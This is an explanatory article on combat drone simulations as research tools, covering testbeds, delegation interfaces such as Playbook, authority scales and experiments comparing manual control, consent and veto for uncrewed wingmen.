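# Combat drone simulations as tests of autonomy, delegation and human control

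## What is a combat drone simulation, and what can be tested in one?

A combat drone simulation is a computer model of a military mission in which at least some of the aircraft have no crew. Engineers use these simulations to develop the software that flies the aircraft. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use them to give a person a mission and several software-driven aircraft. They then record which tasks the person hands over, how closely the person checks the software's work, and what happens when the software makes a mistake.

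An unmanned combat aerial vehicle (UCAV) carries weapons, or takes part directly in combat, with no crew aboard. A collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) is the US name for a semi-autonomous UCAV that flies with crewed fighters and takes orders from their crews. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare and reconnaissance among the CCA's missions. It gives the Air Force's planning figure as 1,000 aircraft, two for each of 500 advanced fighters, and reports that Air Force officials have estimated that a CCA might cost about a third as much as a crewed fighter. Army Recognition (2026) reported that in April 2026 two prototypes were already flying and the Air Force planned to acquire more than 150 CCAs before fiscal year 2031.

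### From flying to supervising

A fighter pilot with two uncrewed wingmen cannot fly three aircraft by hand. Taking the pilot out of the cockpit does not save labour by itself. In the mid-2000s a Predator, the best-known US armed drone of the time, still needed a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, and a full system of four aircraft employed 55 people. Labour is saved only when software takes over the flying. Hughes, Rothwell and colleagues (2015), in *Supervisory Presentation for Research, Information, Integration and Testing (SPRINT)*, describe the crew's role as changing from flying to supervising. This change lets one person handle several aircraft. It is usually called supervisory control, in which the person sets goals and monitors the vehicles without steering them.

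An agent is software that chooses actions for one or more aircraft in pursuit of a goal. Autonomy is the agent's freedom to make those choices without waiting for a person, and it can vary by task within a single aircraft. For example, a drone may pick its own route but need permission to label something a target. The agent's authority level for each kind of task determines whether it may act alone, must ask first, or may only advise. Delegation means giving the agent a task, with limits on how it may do it, and leaving the details to the agent.

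Whether delegation works depends partly on the person's trust, which is an attitude, and partly on reliance, which is what the person lets the agent do. A pilot who distrusts a wingman may still accept its suggestions because there is no time to check them. Researchers call trust calibrated when it is high where the agent performs well and low where it performs badly.

A human-in-the-loop simulation is one in which a real person takes part, but that person does not necessarily approve each use of a weapon.

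### Inside a testbed

A testbed is a simulation that researchers can reconfigure for many experiments. AvantGuard, which a small games company built for the US Air Force Research Laboratory between 2005 and 2007, is a useful example because Jacobson, Waugh and colleagues (2007) describe its components one by one in *AvantGuard*. The player protects a lightly armed convoy on its way through a hostile town, with three drones scouting ahead. The drones carry only cameras, so they are not UCAVs, but the player, like a CCA pilot, must divide attention among several aircraft that operate largely on their own.

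The flight model sets how high and how fast each drone can fly, how tightly it can turn and how much turbulence shakes it. Jacobson and colleagues kept this part simple because the player chooses where the drones go but doesn't fly them directly. The sensors are simulated daylight, night-vision or infrared cameras, each of which feeds a video window. The enemy forces are lookouts, gunmen and bombs, scattered among market traders, parked cars and heaps of rubbish. Every object that might set off an alarm is labelled with how threatening it looks (on a scale from 0 to 1), whether it really is a threat, and its class of threat. A roadside bomb explodes when the convoy touches an invisible trigger in the road. Each hit reduces the convoy's "health", and the session ends when health reaches zero.

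The agent's four tasks are to search the town, detect threats, assess the danger on each street and reroute the convoy. To choose a new route, it gives every block a threat value and uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network, to find the route with the lowest total threat. Each task has ten authority levels, which makes 10,000 possible combinations. The most important step is from level 5 to level 6. At level 5, the agent needs the player's consent for a new flight path and discards the path if the player has not approved it within 100 seconds. At level 6, the player can only veto the path, and the agent treats 100 seconds without a response as acceptance.

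AvantGuard's threat detector reads the labels of objects in a camera's field of view instead of analysing images, and raises an alarm if an object's "looks threatening" number exceeds a threshold. A second setting controls how much the detector relies on an object's appearance and how much on whether it is actually a threat. If it relies only on appearance, it flags an innocent man who looks suspicious and misses a well-disguised bomb. If it relies only on the truth, it recognises every real threat in view. The researcher therefore chooses how accurate the detector is, so nothing a player does in AvantGuard can show whether real target-recognition software works.

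The operator's display combines a three-dimensional model of the town with a map, the video windows and a timeline. The player can drag the timeline back to replay events, or forward to see where the convoy and drones should be, while the mission continues. The experimenter's station has a slider for each of the four tasks and lists the functions that each level switches on. The data log summarises each session in one row of 43 columns. These include how many of the agent's proposals the player approved, rejected, let lapse or never saw, and how many threats the player found out of those the drones flew over. Later testbeds aimed to save much more. Rowe, Spriggs and colleagues (2018), in *Fusion Framework*, set out to record the state of every component about 30 times a second, so that users could replay it.

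Jacobson and colleagues propose using the simulation to compare two settings, 8723 and 8823, where each digit gives the level for one task. Only the detection level differs. At level 7, the player can watch the video in which the agent finds threats. At level 8, the video and timeline are hidden unless the player asks for the picture. In both settings the player must steer the convoy around the threats the agent marks, so lower convoy health in 8823 would suggest that hiding the agent's evidence makes the player a worse supervisor. They reported no results from this experiment.

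*Autonomous Flight Testbed (AFT)* (Holec, Hockensmith and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator at the US Air Force Academy in which the participant sits in a cockpit, flies a simulated F-35 with a throttle and stick modelled on the real ones, and commands three autonomous F-16s. The commercial program Prepar3D simulates the flight and the F-35's displays. The centre monitor shows the view from the cockpit, and another shows the F-16s joining formation. A printed card, like the kneeboard pilots strap to their legs, lists call signs and targets.

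The mission is suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means finding and disabling radars and missile sites. The easier version has three missile sites. The participant may send all the F-16 wingmen and supervise, attack each site in turn, or combine the F-16s with the F-35's own weapons. The harder version adds two enemy aircraft and a fourth site, which the F-35 must destroy itself, so the participant cannot finish without using the wingmen. Throughout, the participant must stay below 12,000 feet above the ground, pull no more than 6 G and keep between 300 and 500 knots while attacking. Because of these limits, supervision competes with flying for the participant's attention, whereas an AvantGuard player only supervises.

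Holec and colleagues describe the cockpit in far more detail than how the F-16s choose their actions. That is enough for some studies, because the testbed also allows for the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person plays the part of the software and the wingman need not be autonomous. Six cadets with 0 to 17 flying hours tried an early version, on the easier mission only. Each area had so many possible targets that they had trouble selecting the right one, and the team revised the controls and instructions. The trial provides evidence about the simulator, which has to work before anyone can learn much about trust in the wingmen.

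### Live, virtual and constructive

The armed forces sort simulations by what is real in them. Live simulation puts real people in real aircraft, virtual simulation puts real people in simulators, and constructive simulation puts simulated people in simulated aircraft. Most experiments mix them. AvantGuard on a desktop computer and the Academy's F-35 cockpit are both virtual, with constructive enemies, although the cockpit is much closer to the real task. When a pilot in a real aircraft fights opponents that exist only on its displays, the pilot's side is live and the opponents are constructive. If the UCAV is not ready, the test team can use another real aircraft in its place, called a surrogate.

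At the far end of the scale, every aircraft is real. *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* (Hodges, 2025), written for the Air Force Research Laboratory, describes an air combat training event in Florida in which the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyrie drones. The old categories don't fit this event well, because a Valkyrie is a real aircraft with nobody in it, real or simulated.

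In *Appropriately Representing Military Tasks for Human-Machine Teaming Research*, Tossell, Kim and colleagues (2020) argue that the level of realism should suit the research question. A study of whether pilots can fly and supervise at once needs something like a cockpit, but a study of how people respond to false alarms may need only a screen and a believable alarm.

Simulation is cheaper and safer than real flight because a crash destroys nothing, and a cadet with no flying hours can take part. Researchers can also study aircraft and jobs that do not exist yet, as with AvantGuard. Repeatability matters at least as much. AvantGuard's detector contains no random element, so each participant faces an agent that makes its errors by the same rules. The drawback is that people learn a predictable mission quickly, so the researcher needs several equivalent ones. Most importantly, the experimenter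 decides when the agent fails. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), participants commanded four CCAs from an F-16 simulator while an experimenter at a separate station set whether the CCAs' combined sensors classified each of five contacts correctly. Such errors may be rare and badly timed in a real aircraft, and no one could responsibly arrange them in combat.

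### What is under test, and how researchers measure it

A simulation can test the agent, the person, or the two together, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents for an Air Force project on missile evasion, and engineers ran them through simplified, randomised scenarios to find which evaded best. Scielzo and Lin instead fixed the agent's accuracy in advance and observed the person. Studies of the two together concern qualities that neither has alone. *Loyal Wingman Assessment* (Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama, 2024) proposes measuring how natural and comfortable an autonomous wingman's movements seem to the pilots in its formation, a measure on which an agent could do badly even if it won every simulated fight.

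The most direct measure is the mission score, which covers targets destroyed, threats avoided and time taken. It shows whether the team succeeded but not how hard the person had to work, so researchers usually add the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They normally fill it in after a mission, so the total can be moderate even if one minute was overwhelming.

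Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will come next. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), a common measure, asks participants to rate their own awareness, but people who missed a threat may not know that they missed it. Eye tracking avoids self-report by recording where a person looks and for how long. Some researchers also treat frequent glances at an agent's display as a sign of doubt. But gaze depends on the task, and *Mapping Cognitive Fidelity in Joint Cognitive Systems*, a meta-analysis of 26 eye-tracking studies, found that the link between gaze and performance varied strongly with how well a simulation preserved the mental work of the real job.

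In *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) used several of these measures in a preliminary study with a simulated Rafale, a French fighter jet. Participants flew the same strike mission with no assistance, with a conventional autopilot, and with an AI system that offered to take over altitude and heading.

| Average result | No assistance | Autopilot | AI system |
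|---|---|---|---|
| Mission performance | 64% | 81% | 89% |
| Missed strikes | 33% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| NASA-TLX workload (out of 20) | 14.4 | 13.4 | 12.6 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that more autonomy improved performance and reduced workload. However, most of the performance gain was already present with the ordinary autopilot. They also list the sessions in a repeating order, with the AI system last in each round, so practice may explain part of the further improvement seen with the AI system.

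## How does a person delegate a task to a simulated combat aircraft?

The AI system in the Rafale study offered to take over two narrow jobs, altitude and heading. Someone who commands several UCAVs has to hand over much larger jobs, such as searching a valley or closing an airfield, and has to convey what counts as doing them well. Joystick control avoids this problem but, as with the Predator, saves no labour. A fully written program would also avoid it, but the programmer would have to foresee every situation. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes work for a US military research programme that aimed to let one person control five or more UCAVs in a realistic simulation.

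Delegation lies between these extremes. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* sets out what it requires. The person stays responsible for the outcome and must be able to give detailed or loose orders, as the situation requires. The agent must know the work well, and the person must know the limits of that knowledge. They also need a shared language for tasks, goals and constraints. Each decision the agent may make without checking back saves the person some work, so delegating cautiously leaves the person with more to do.

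### Calling a play

Christopher Miller, Raja Parasuraman and others developed the best-known language of this kind, Playbook, from the late 1990s. The name comes from American football, where a quarterback calls a play and the rest of the team know the goal and roughly what each of them should do. The call takes a second because the team learned the play beforehand.

Playbook's equivalent of that training is a task model, which is a tree of tasks and the known ways of doing each one. In Miller and colleagues' partial model for UCAVs, "perform mission" branches into combat air patrol, air attack and ground attack. A ground attack must include an ingress (the flight in), an attack on the target and an egress (the flight out). It may also include defence suppression, which can be done by artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The ingress must begin with take-off. Assembling in formation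 is optional but must come before the flight to the objective.

The operator and the planning software use the same task tree, so when the operator calls "ground attack", the planner can determine that it still needs a target and that it may choose the route itself. The operator can make the order more specific by selecting tasks further down the tree or by filling in details, such as a location. The operator can stop at any level, and the order is ready to fly once it contains enough for the planner to complete the plan. Operators would not want to specify every detail. Miller and colleagues imagine a plan that sets the flaps to 3.17 degrees at a particular hundredth of a second, and point out that it would be out of date long before take-off.

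A pilot in the air might mark an area and tell an unmanned wingman only to "reconnoitre" it. The wingman may take any path at any speed. The order is quick to give, but it leaves the pilot little control over how the wingman approaches the area. A pilot who cares about the approach has to spend time specifying it.

Miller describes a prototype for planning unmanned combat air vehicle (UCAV) missions from the ground. It first offers three plays: interdiction, airfield denial, and suppression of enemy air defenses (SEAD). An operator who picks airfield denial must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which is easiest to do on the map. The operator can then press "Finish Plan", or open the ingress task, choose between flying in formation and flying dispersed, and continue to more detailed choices further down the task tree. A workable plan for several aircraft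 took at least five selections.

The planner checks the plan against fuel, deadlines and available aircraft while the operator is still building it, and can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. When the operator hands the plan over, the planner either completes it within the operator's instructions or reports why it cannot, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's fuel range. A separate component adjusts the finished plan moment by moment in flight and passes commands to the flight controls. Miller and colleagues often required the operator to supply details, such as the choice of target, that the software could have chosen.

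The prototype showed that software could turn a short order into a complete plan, but it provided no evidence that people command aircraft better this way. Miller called the work a proof of concept and acknowledged that his team had not yet run rigorous trials with people, although the first experiments on Playbook-like interfaces were about to appear.

### Five ways to give an order

Miller distinguishes five methods of delegation by what the person specifies and what the agent must then do. A commander can combine them freely. The examples below apply each method to the same enemy airfield.

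| Method | Example of an order | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "No aircraft can take off from this airfield by 06:00." | Bring this about by any available means, or report that it cannot |
| Full or partial plan | "Fly an airfield-denial mission, and suppress the air defences before the attack." | Carry out the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it cannot |
| Negative constraint | "Do not fly through this valley." | Avoid the action or state, or report that it cannot |
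| Positive constraint | "Use these two aircraft and meet at this point afterwards." | Include the action or state, or report that it cannot |
| Priorities | "Keeping our aircraft safe matters more than finishing early." | Choose the options that score best by these values |

The difference between a goal and a plan matters when things go wrong. If the aircraft fly the attack as ordered but the bombs miss the runway, an agent given only the plan has met its obligation, while an agent given the goal must attack again or report failure. But a commander who gives a goal with no constraints authorises any available means, including methods that he or she may never have considered.

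Priorities, which Miller also calls policy, suit a commander who has to give instructions well before knowing what will happen. The commander assigns values to kinds of outcome, and the software adds up the values of the outcomes each option would produce. Miller's team built such a system to share out radio bandwidth on a battlefield network. One rule might give any request for weather information an importance of 0.2. A more specific rule might raise that to 0.8 when a reconnaissance unit asks for weather data to be sent from a named satellite to a named division. The software checks the rules in order, normally from most to least specific, and applies the first that matches.

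The system also needs a rule for when commanders at different ranks disagree about what matters. In Miller's example, the policy of the commander directly responsible gives a request an importance of 0.9. The next commander up gives it 0.5, and the rule at that level is that the superior's number replaces the subordinate's. The commander above that gives it 0.7, and the rule there is to average the two, so the request ends up with 0.6, a number none of the three commanders chose. An agent that acts on combined priorities may therefore follow everyone's instructions and still do something that no single commander would have ordered.

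Miller's UCAV prototype accepted only plans and positive constraints. To accept negative constraints, it would have needed an addition to the interface and a planner that respected them. To accept goals, it would have needed a different task model, because a tree of actions only implies each action's purpose. The bandwidth system handled priorities, but it was separate software. Miller thought combining all five methods would be fairly easy, but his team had not built a system that did so.

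### What the order leaves unsaid

Even a careful mixture of the five methods leaves most things unstated. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, gives the example of the "Hail Mary", a play in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The players can run and dodge in endless ways and still be carrying out the same play. Shooting their opponents might well help the pass succeed, but the captain does not need to forbid it, because the players already know from the rules and conventions of their society that they must not.

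Miller calls this store of unstated rules and priorities the "backplane". People also use it to judge when to depart from an order. A quarterback who cannot make the pass may run with the ball instead, because the team wants to gain ground by any legal means left. An agent has only the backplane that its engineers gave it. The control systems that Miller's team had connected to Playbook had a few of these rules, such as flying to a set point when the radio link fails or raising an alert when fuel reaches the minimum for getting home. He proposed applying the rules earlier, so that the software would warn the pilot before starting any play that would bring fuel down to that minimum.

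Miller argues that delegation can still make trust more accurate, because an explicit order gives the person something to compare the agent's behaviour with. If the result is wrong, the person can ask whether the agent received the order, understood it and was able to carry it out. This comparison works less well for expectations the order leaves unstated. Even when the order is clear, a pilot may blame a wingman for breaking a rule nobody gave it, or trust it to follow a rule it never had.

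### QinetiQ's agents and the problem of asking permission

Playbook's planner fills in the details of a task the operator has chosen. By the mid-2000s QinetiQ, a British defence research company, had built a system whose software could also suggest the next task. Its engineers described it as a decision-making partnership between the operator and a team of unmanned aircraft. They tested the system with human operators in a detailed simulation before a 2007 flight trial that combined one real aircraft with three simulated ones.

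The system divides the work among several kinds of agent. The operator deals with a user agent, which passes orders to the other agents and returns their reports and proposals. If a task needs several aircraft, a group agent divides it among them, and each aircraft's own UAV agent carries out its share. Other agents call on specialist planners for particular calculations, such as finding a route. The agents regroup as the mission progresses, so two aircraft that searched separate areas can join in a single attack without the operator reorganising the team.

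The agents' goals come from three sources. The operator sets some directly, such as searching a particular area. The agents can propose others, such as attacking a vehicle found during the search that may be a missile launcher. The rest are internal to the system, such as getting an aircraft to its starting point, and the operator doesn't handle them individually. A scale of authority levels called PACT determines how much the agents can do without the operator's permission.

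The trouble in the trials came from the goals that the agents proposed. When the agents needed permission, they stopped and asked for it. Operators felt pressed to answer and rejected proposals when they were unsure, then found that the agents did not make those proposals again.

Rejecting the goal was the safe choice for an operator who couldn't yet tell whether the object was a target, because it prevented an attack. But the interface registered this uncertainty as a refusal, so the agents abandoned a possible target that the operator might have approved after a better look. A human wingman would probably have flown closer and reported back.

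Requiring the operator's consent was not enough to prevent this, because the operator could stop an attack but lacked the information to decide well when to do so. The waiting agents added time pressure. A longer deadline would have eased that pressure but given the operator no new information about the vehicle.

QinetiQ addressed this problem by treating a proposed goal as a joint goal of the operator and the agents. In theories of teamwork, partners with a joint goal must tell each other whether it is achievable and still worth pursuing. So when the operator is unsure about a proposal, the agents send the images needed to judge it. The goal stays open in the meantime, and the operator can still refuse it.

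This is the developers' own account of a fault they found while putting the system together. It is good evidence that such a fault can arise even when every agent follows its rules, but it doesn't show how often operators would reject real targets or how much the images improved their decisions.

### Task-based guidance

Axel Schulte's group at the Bundeswehr University in Munich has developed a related method called task-based guidance. The pilot of a crewed aircraft gives high-level tasks to agents aboard the unmanned ones, which must interpret the tasks, break them into steps and carry them out. The pilot begins by selecting something on the map, such as a building or a road, and then chooses what should happen to it, whereas a Playbook operator usually begins with a type of mission and works down to the details.

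Dudek and Schulte, in *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, define a task by its action, target, success criteria and constraints. The pilot must always give the action and the target. The software can often infer the success criteria from the action, and constraints such as a camera angle are optional. They separate specifying a task from assigning it, which means deciding which aircraft will do it and when. This is useful because a pilot may care much more about one of these than the other. For example, a pilot may want a radar attacked in a particular way by any available aircraft, or may want to move a particular aircraft away from danger and accept almost any task that does so.

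*Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte, 2021) describes a fast-jet simulator whose cockpit display shows every aircraft's tasks on a timeline. The pilot can give a task to the whole team and let the planner choose the aircraft, or choose the aircraft and let the planner fit the task into its schedule. The pilot can also set the task's place in the sequence or its exact start time. When the pilot inserts a task, the planner works out how it affects the others. For example, if the new task delays one aircraft's reconnaissance of a building, and another aircraft must wait for that reconnaissance before attacking, the planner delays the attack too.

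The group chose a central planner after trying more independent agents. In one earlier design, agents aboard up to five aircraft negotiated among themselves how to divide a complex task. Pilots lost track of what the team was doing, found it harder to control and checked it less than they should have. In another design, the agents acted as the pilot's partners and pursued the mission on their own initiative, but the pilot found their combined behaviour hard to follow. With a central planner, the pilot has a single schedule to inspect and can change it in one place.

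Eight German Air Force pilots tested the planner against manual scheduling. Each commanded a team of UCAVs through two missions with the planner and two without, and missile sites appeared without warning during the missions. The planner saved an average of 0.9 seconds per delegation, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.28 to 1.62 seconds. This average excludes delegations that took over 20 seconds, far more of which came from manual scheduling than from the planner. Most of the excluded delegations were tasks on which other tasks depended, so the pilot had to rearrange the rest of the schedule by hand. A separate comparison of dependent tasks also favoured the planner. The average therefore probably understates the planner's value in the hard cases. However, the test treated over 400 delegations as independent, even though the same eight pilots made them all.

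Heilemann and colleagues also conclude that the planner made errors less likely, but the evidence is weak, since pilots made three planning errors without it and two with it. Recovery time differed more. Pilots took about 180 seconds to find and correct an error when scheduling by hand and about 20 seconds with the planner, which flagged the conflict. With only five errors in total, the team did not test this difference statistically.

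When a situation called for several aircraft to work together, pilots gave a single order to the team 81% of the time and built the plan from individual tasks the rest of the time. The team order was 9.5 seconds faster on average. The planner turned these orders into 105 tasks for individual aircraft. Pilots later reassigned nine of them, all of which the planner had given to the pilot's own fighter. The planner had treated the crewed jet as one more available aircraft, while these pilots evidently assumed that a commander would not be given tasks. The planner lacked a backplane rule to prevent this, a minor omission that did no harm here.

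The pilots reported high trust in the system, but the simulated UCAVs did not fail as real ones would. Heilemann and colleagues recommend adding failures in future studies. The researchers had also made the fighter so easy to fly that the autopilot was on more than 70% of the time. The times and ratings therefore come from pilots who could give most of their attention to delegating.

Later German designs move more of the planning from the pilot to the software. *Optimization-Based Automated Tasking for Complex Multi-Drone Missions* (Mendes Pedro and Schulte, 2025) proposes a "Quick Tactics" menu for helicopter pilots commanding many drones. The pilot picks a tactic, such as a coordinated attack. The system then selects a team, divides the work, sets details such as approach speed and presents a plan, which the pilot can accept, reject or change. In an attack, the pilot must personally confirm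 that each target is a threat and, afterwards, that the drones have destroyed it. To speed this up, sensors would point at each target automatically while the drones are on their way, so the picture is ready when the pilot has to decide. QinetiQ's trials had led to much the same solution.

In *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams*, Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich (2026) describe a fighter display on which the pilot chooses between complete plans. In their example, eight drones are on their way to strike an airfield when a missile site appears near the runway. The software offers two replacement plans, and the pilot compares them with the current one by expected success, risk, timing and use of resources. One plan might destroy more targets, while another might lose fewer drones. Miller's commander would have set such priorities in advance for the planner to apply, whereas this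 pilot expresses them by choosing a plan after seeing the expected consequences. This is easier than putting a number on the value of a drone, but the pilot can only choose from the plans the software offers. Neither Ernst and colleagues nor Mendes Pedro and Schulte had yet evaluated their finished design with pilots.

### One order, from pilot to aircraft

Suppose a pilot with three UCAVs gives this order: "Search the valley for mobile missile launchers and destroy any you find. You have 20 minutes." The pilot doesn't mention that crewed bombers will cross the valley when the time is up.

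The pilot draws the search area on the display, selects the search task and enters the time limit. These inputs do not include the purpose of the search, which is to protect the bombers. A launcher one kilometre outside the area could threaten them just as much as one inside it, but the agents have no reason to look for it. A human wingman who had attended the briefing would know why the valley mattered and might look beyond the boundary.

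The software then needs a measure of success. Mendes Pedro and Schulte count an area search as successful if it detects every target in the area. But the agents have no count of the launchers, so they cannot verify that they have found them all. The planner instead chooses flight paths that give the best chance of detection within the time limit, so the task of finding the launchers becomes one of searching as well as possible for 20 minutes. If the agents report finding nothing, the pilot may conclude that the valley is empty, though the search cannot establish that.

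Next the planner assigns aircraft. If the area is 120 square kilometres and one aircraft can search two square kilometres a minute, each can cover 40 square kilometres in the time allowed, so the search needs all three. The pilot may have assumed that one would stay close to protect the crewed fighter. Mendes Pedro and Schulte let the pilot stop the automation from assigning certain aircraft, but the pilot has to think of doing this before approving the plan.

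Each aircraft now receives a third of the valley and a route. The most efficient route may run along the open valley floor, in full view of any launcher's crew. A trained pilot would consider that without being told, but the agent will account for it only if its engineers included exposure to the enemy in the planning or the commander forbade the route. Dudek and Schulte recommend that the agent describe its intended chain of actions before it starts, which gives the pilot a chance to spot the problem, but only if there is time to read the description.

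Ten minutes in, one of the aircraft detects a large vehicle under trees. The order was to destroy any launcher that the aircraft "find", but a sensor can detect a vehicle without establishing what it is. If the software treats detection as finding, it will propose an attack on what may be a timber lorry. If the pilot rejects the proposal because the picture is unclear, agents like QinetiQ's original ones will drop the proposal, and if the vehicle is a launcher, it will still be there when the bombers arrive. QinetiQ's repaired agents keep the proposal open while the aircraft obtains a better image.

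That closer look takes the aircraft away from its search. If the pilot confirms a launcher, the attack may require a second aircraft, because Mendes Pedro and Schulte's planner assigns more than one to a target when one aircraft is too unlikely to destroy it. That would leave only one of the three aircraft searching. The search and the strike compete for the same aircraft and the same 20 minutes, but the pilot ordered them as if they were one job and didn't say which had priority. The planner therefore can't determine from the order whether to finish the search first or attack at once.

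The last step is to check whether the weapon destroyed the target. In Mendes Pedro and Schulte's model, a fixed number of hits always destroys a target, so the agent could count hits. A real launcher may survive a hit or be a decoy, which is one reason to have the pilot confirm the result from an image. But the message "launcher destroyed" covers only the strike. If the attack left a quarter of the valley unsearched, the bombers' crews need to know that too, and the agents will report it only if someone made search coverage part of the task.

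## How much authority should the aircraft have, and who should change it?

The pilot who sent three UCAVs to search the valley could let them choose their own flight paths but would probably want to approve any attack. Each approval takes the pilot time, and the aircraft may have to wait for it. If they act without asking, the pilot saves that time but has to catch any mistakes afterward. Since about 2000, researchers have used simulators to compare authority levels. They have also tried changing the level during a mission, either on the operator's command or automatically.

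### Scales of authority

Many authority scales derive from one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. Like AvantGuard's, it has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. Levels 8 and 9 differ from level 7 only in whether the computer reports what it has done. At level 10 it ignores the person.

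UCAV designers have also used a shorter, four-step scale: manual, permission (another name for consent), veto and autonomous. Under manual control, the operator makes the plan and carries it out, while an autonomous agent plans and acts without waiting for anyone.

QinetiQ's agents used PACT (Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks), which British defence researchers had devised for the pilot of a crewed fast jet. Taylor, Brown and Dickson's *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* describes each PACT setting as a contract that limits what the computer may do in a particular task. The four middle levels are named after army terms for one unit supporting another, which military users would already know.

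| PACT level | What the computer does | What the pilot does | Nearest step on the four-step scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, commanded | Nothing | Everything | Manual |
| 1, at call | Advises if asked | Decides and acts | Manual |
| 2, advisory | Offers advice | Accepts or ignores the advice, and acts | Manual |
| 3, in support | Offers advice, and acts if authorised | Authorises the action | Permission |
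| 4, direct support | Acts on its own advice unless stopped | Can revoke the action | Veto |
| 5, automatic | Acts | Can interrupt | Autonomous |

Moving from level 3 to level 4 changes the meaning of a pilot's silence from refusal to consent, as does moving from level 5 to level 6 in AvantGuard. A pilot may be silent because a missile is approaching or the radio link has failed, rather than because the plan looks sound. A veto therefore suits reversible decisions, such as a detour that uses a little extra fuel.

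### A different level for each task

Aeronautical engineers in Xi'an, China, combined several levels of authority in a UCAV simulation presented in 2008. One operator directs three aircraft, each carrying two guided missiles, against an island's air defences, which consist of a fire direction centre, three radars and eight missile sites. The aircraft control their own flight and communications. They and the operator share the work of identifying targets, planning tasks and choosing tactics. The operator and the commander keep authority over weapons, under the rules of engagement, the military's orders on when its forces may use force. The engineers set weapon authorisation at manual and thought it should rarely go as far as veto.

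A US account of future uncrewed wingmen divides authority in much the same way. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft will fly and manoeuvre with varying independence, while human flight leads or mission commanders verify and consent to any use of weapons. White (2001) argued for variable authority in *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, at a time when much UCAV research aimed at as much autonomy as possible. In White's account, the division of decisions between operator and aircraft depends on political constraints as well as on the software's intelligence. A change of policy could therefore lower an aircraft's authority without any change to its software.

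Tasks still affect one another when each has its own level. An aircraft that chooses its own route also determines when its camera reaches a suspect vehicle, which side of the vehicle it sees and how much fuel remains for a second look. The pilot may have full authority over the missile and still have to decide from one blurred picture, half a minute before the vehicle drives away. To have real influence over the attack, the pilot may therefore need some influence over the search.

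The Xi'an engineers also had to decide which instruction the aircraft should follow when two conflict. A direct command from the operator comes first, then plans from the control station's software, then the aircraft's own plans. The station's plans rank above the aircraft's because the station also receives information from satellites and other bases. If the radio link fails, the aircraft gains authority over some tasks and carries out its plan alone.

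That rule makes sense for navigation, but it is hard to reconcile with the rule that a person must authorise weapons, since nobody can authorise anything while the link is down. Suppose the link fails after the operator has planned an attack but before approving it. The designers have to specify whether the aircraft cancels the attack or carries it out, because a general instruction to "continue the plan" leaves this unclear.

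### Manual control, consent and veto compared

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, consent and veto in a simulation in which twelve participants directed up to four drones. Performance was best under consent. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues say this was because manual control gave operators no relief from the work, while veto gave them so little part in the decisions that they could lose track of the mission and notice a problem too late.

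Rebensky and colleagues published a larger comparison in 2022. Four simulated drones scouted a desert town to help the participant find a safe road for a convoy. At every level of autonomy, the drones flew themselves, found soldiers and photographed them. The levels differed in how each soldier was labelled friendly, enemy or neutral.

Under manual control, the participant chose the label from a menu. Under advice, the agent gave its opinion in a message, but the participant still had to choose. Under consent, the menu opened with the agent's choice already selected, and the participant confirmed or changed it. Under veto, the agent recorded its label at once, and the participant could reopen the entry to correct it.

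The analysis covers 41 people, just over half of whom had no experience with drones. Everyone worked at all four levels, and the researchers rotated the order so that practice would not favour any one level. Each mission lasted five minutes and contained 26 soldiers, or about one every 12 seconds. The agents missed two soldiers in each mission and, at the three higher levels, mislabelled two more.

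| Result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| NASA-TLX workload | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress questionnaire score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Participants who chose an unsafe road | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness (out of 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Participants identified significantly more soldiers under consent and veto than under manual control and advice, and had less stress and a lower workload. The gain in accuracy was about one soldier per mission.

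The gap between advice and consent seems odd at first, because the agent was equally accurate at both levels and the participant made the final decision at both. The main difference was that under consent the menu already showed the agent's answer, so agreeing took one less step. Participants complained that under advice they still had to categorise every soldier themselves. The agent also "thinks" a soldier is an enemy under advice but has "marked" the soldier as one under consent, and Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made participants doubt the agent. The benefit may therefore have come mainly from less clicking and a more confident message, and little from the agent's greater authority.

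Making agreement easier is a disadvantage when the agent is wrong. Participants left more of its mislabels uncorrected as its authority rose, and they left the most under veto.

Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent over veto, although their main measures (accuracy, workload, stress and rated effectiveness) did not differ significantly between the two. The recommendation depends on error counts. Under veto, participants corrected fewer mislabels and found fewer of the soldiers that the agents had missed, and two people chose an unsafe road, compared with one under consent. The researchers report no significance tests for these counts, and each mission gave a participant only two mistakes of each kind to catch. Still, the pattern agrees with the 2002 result.

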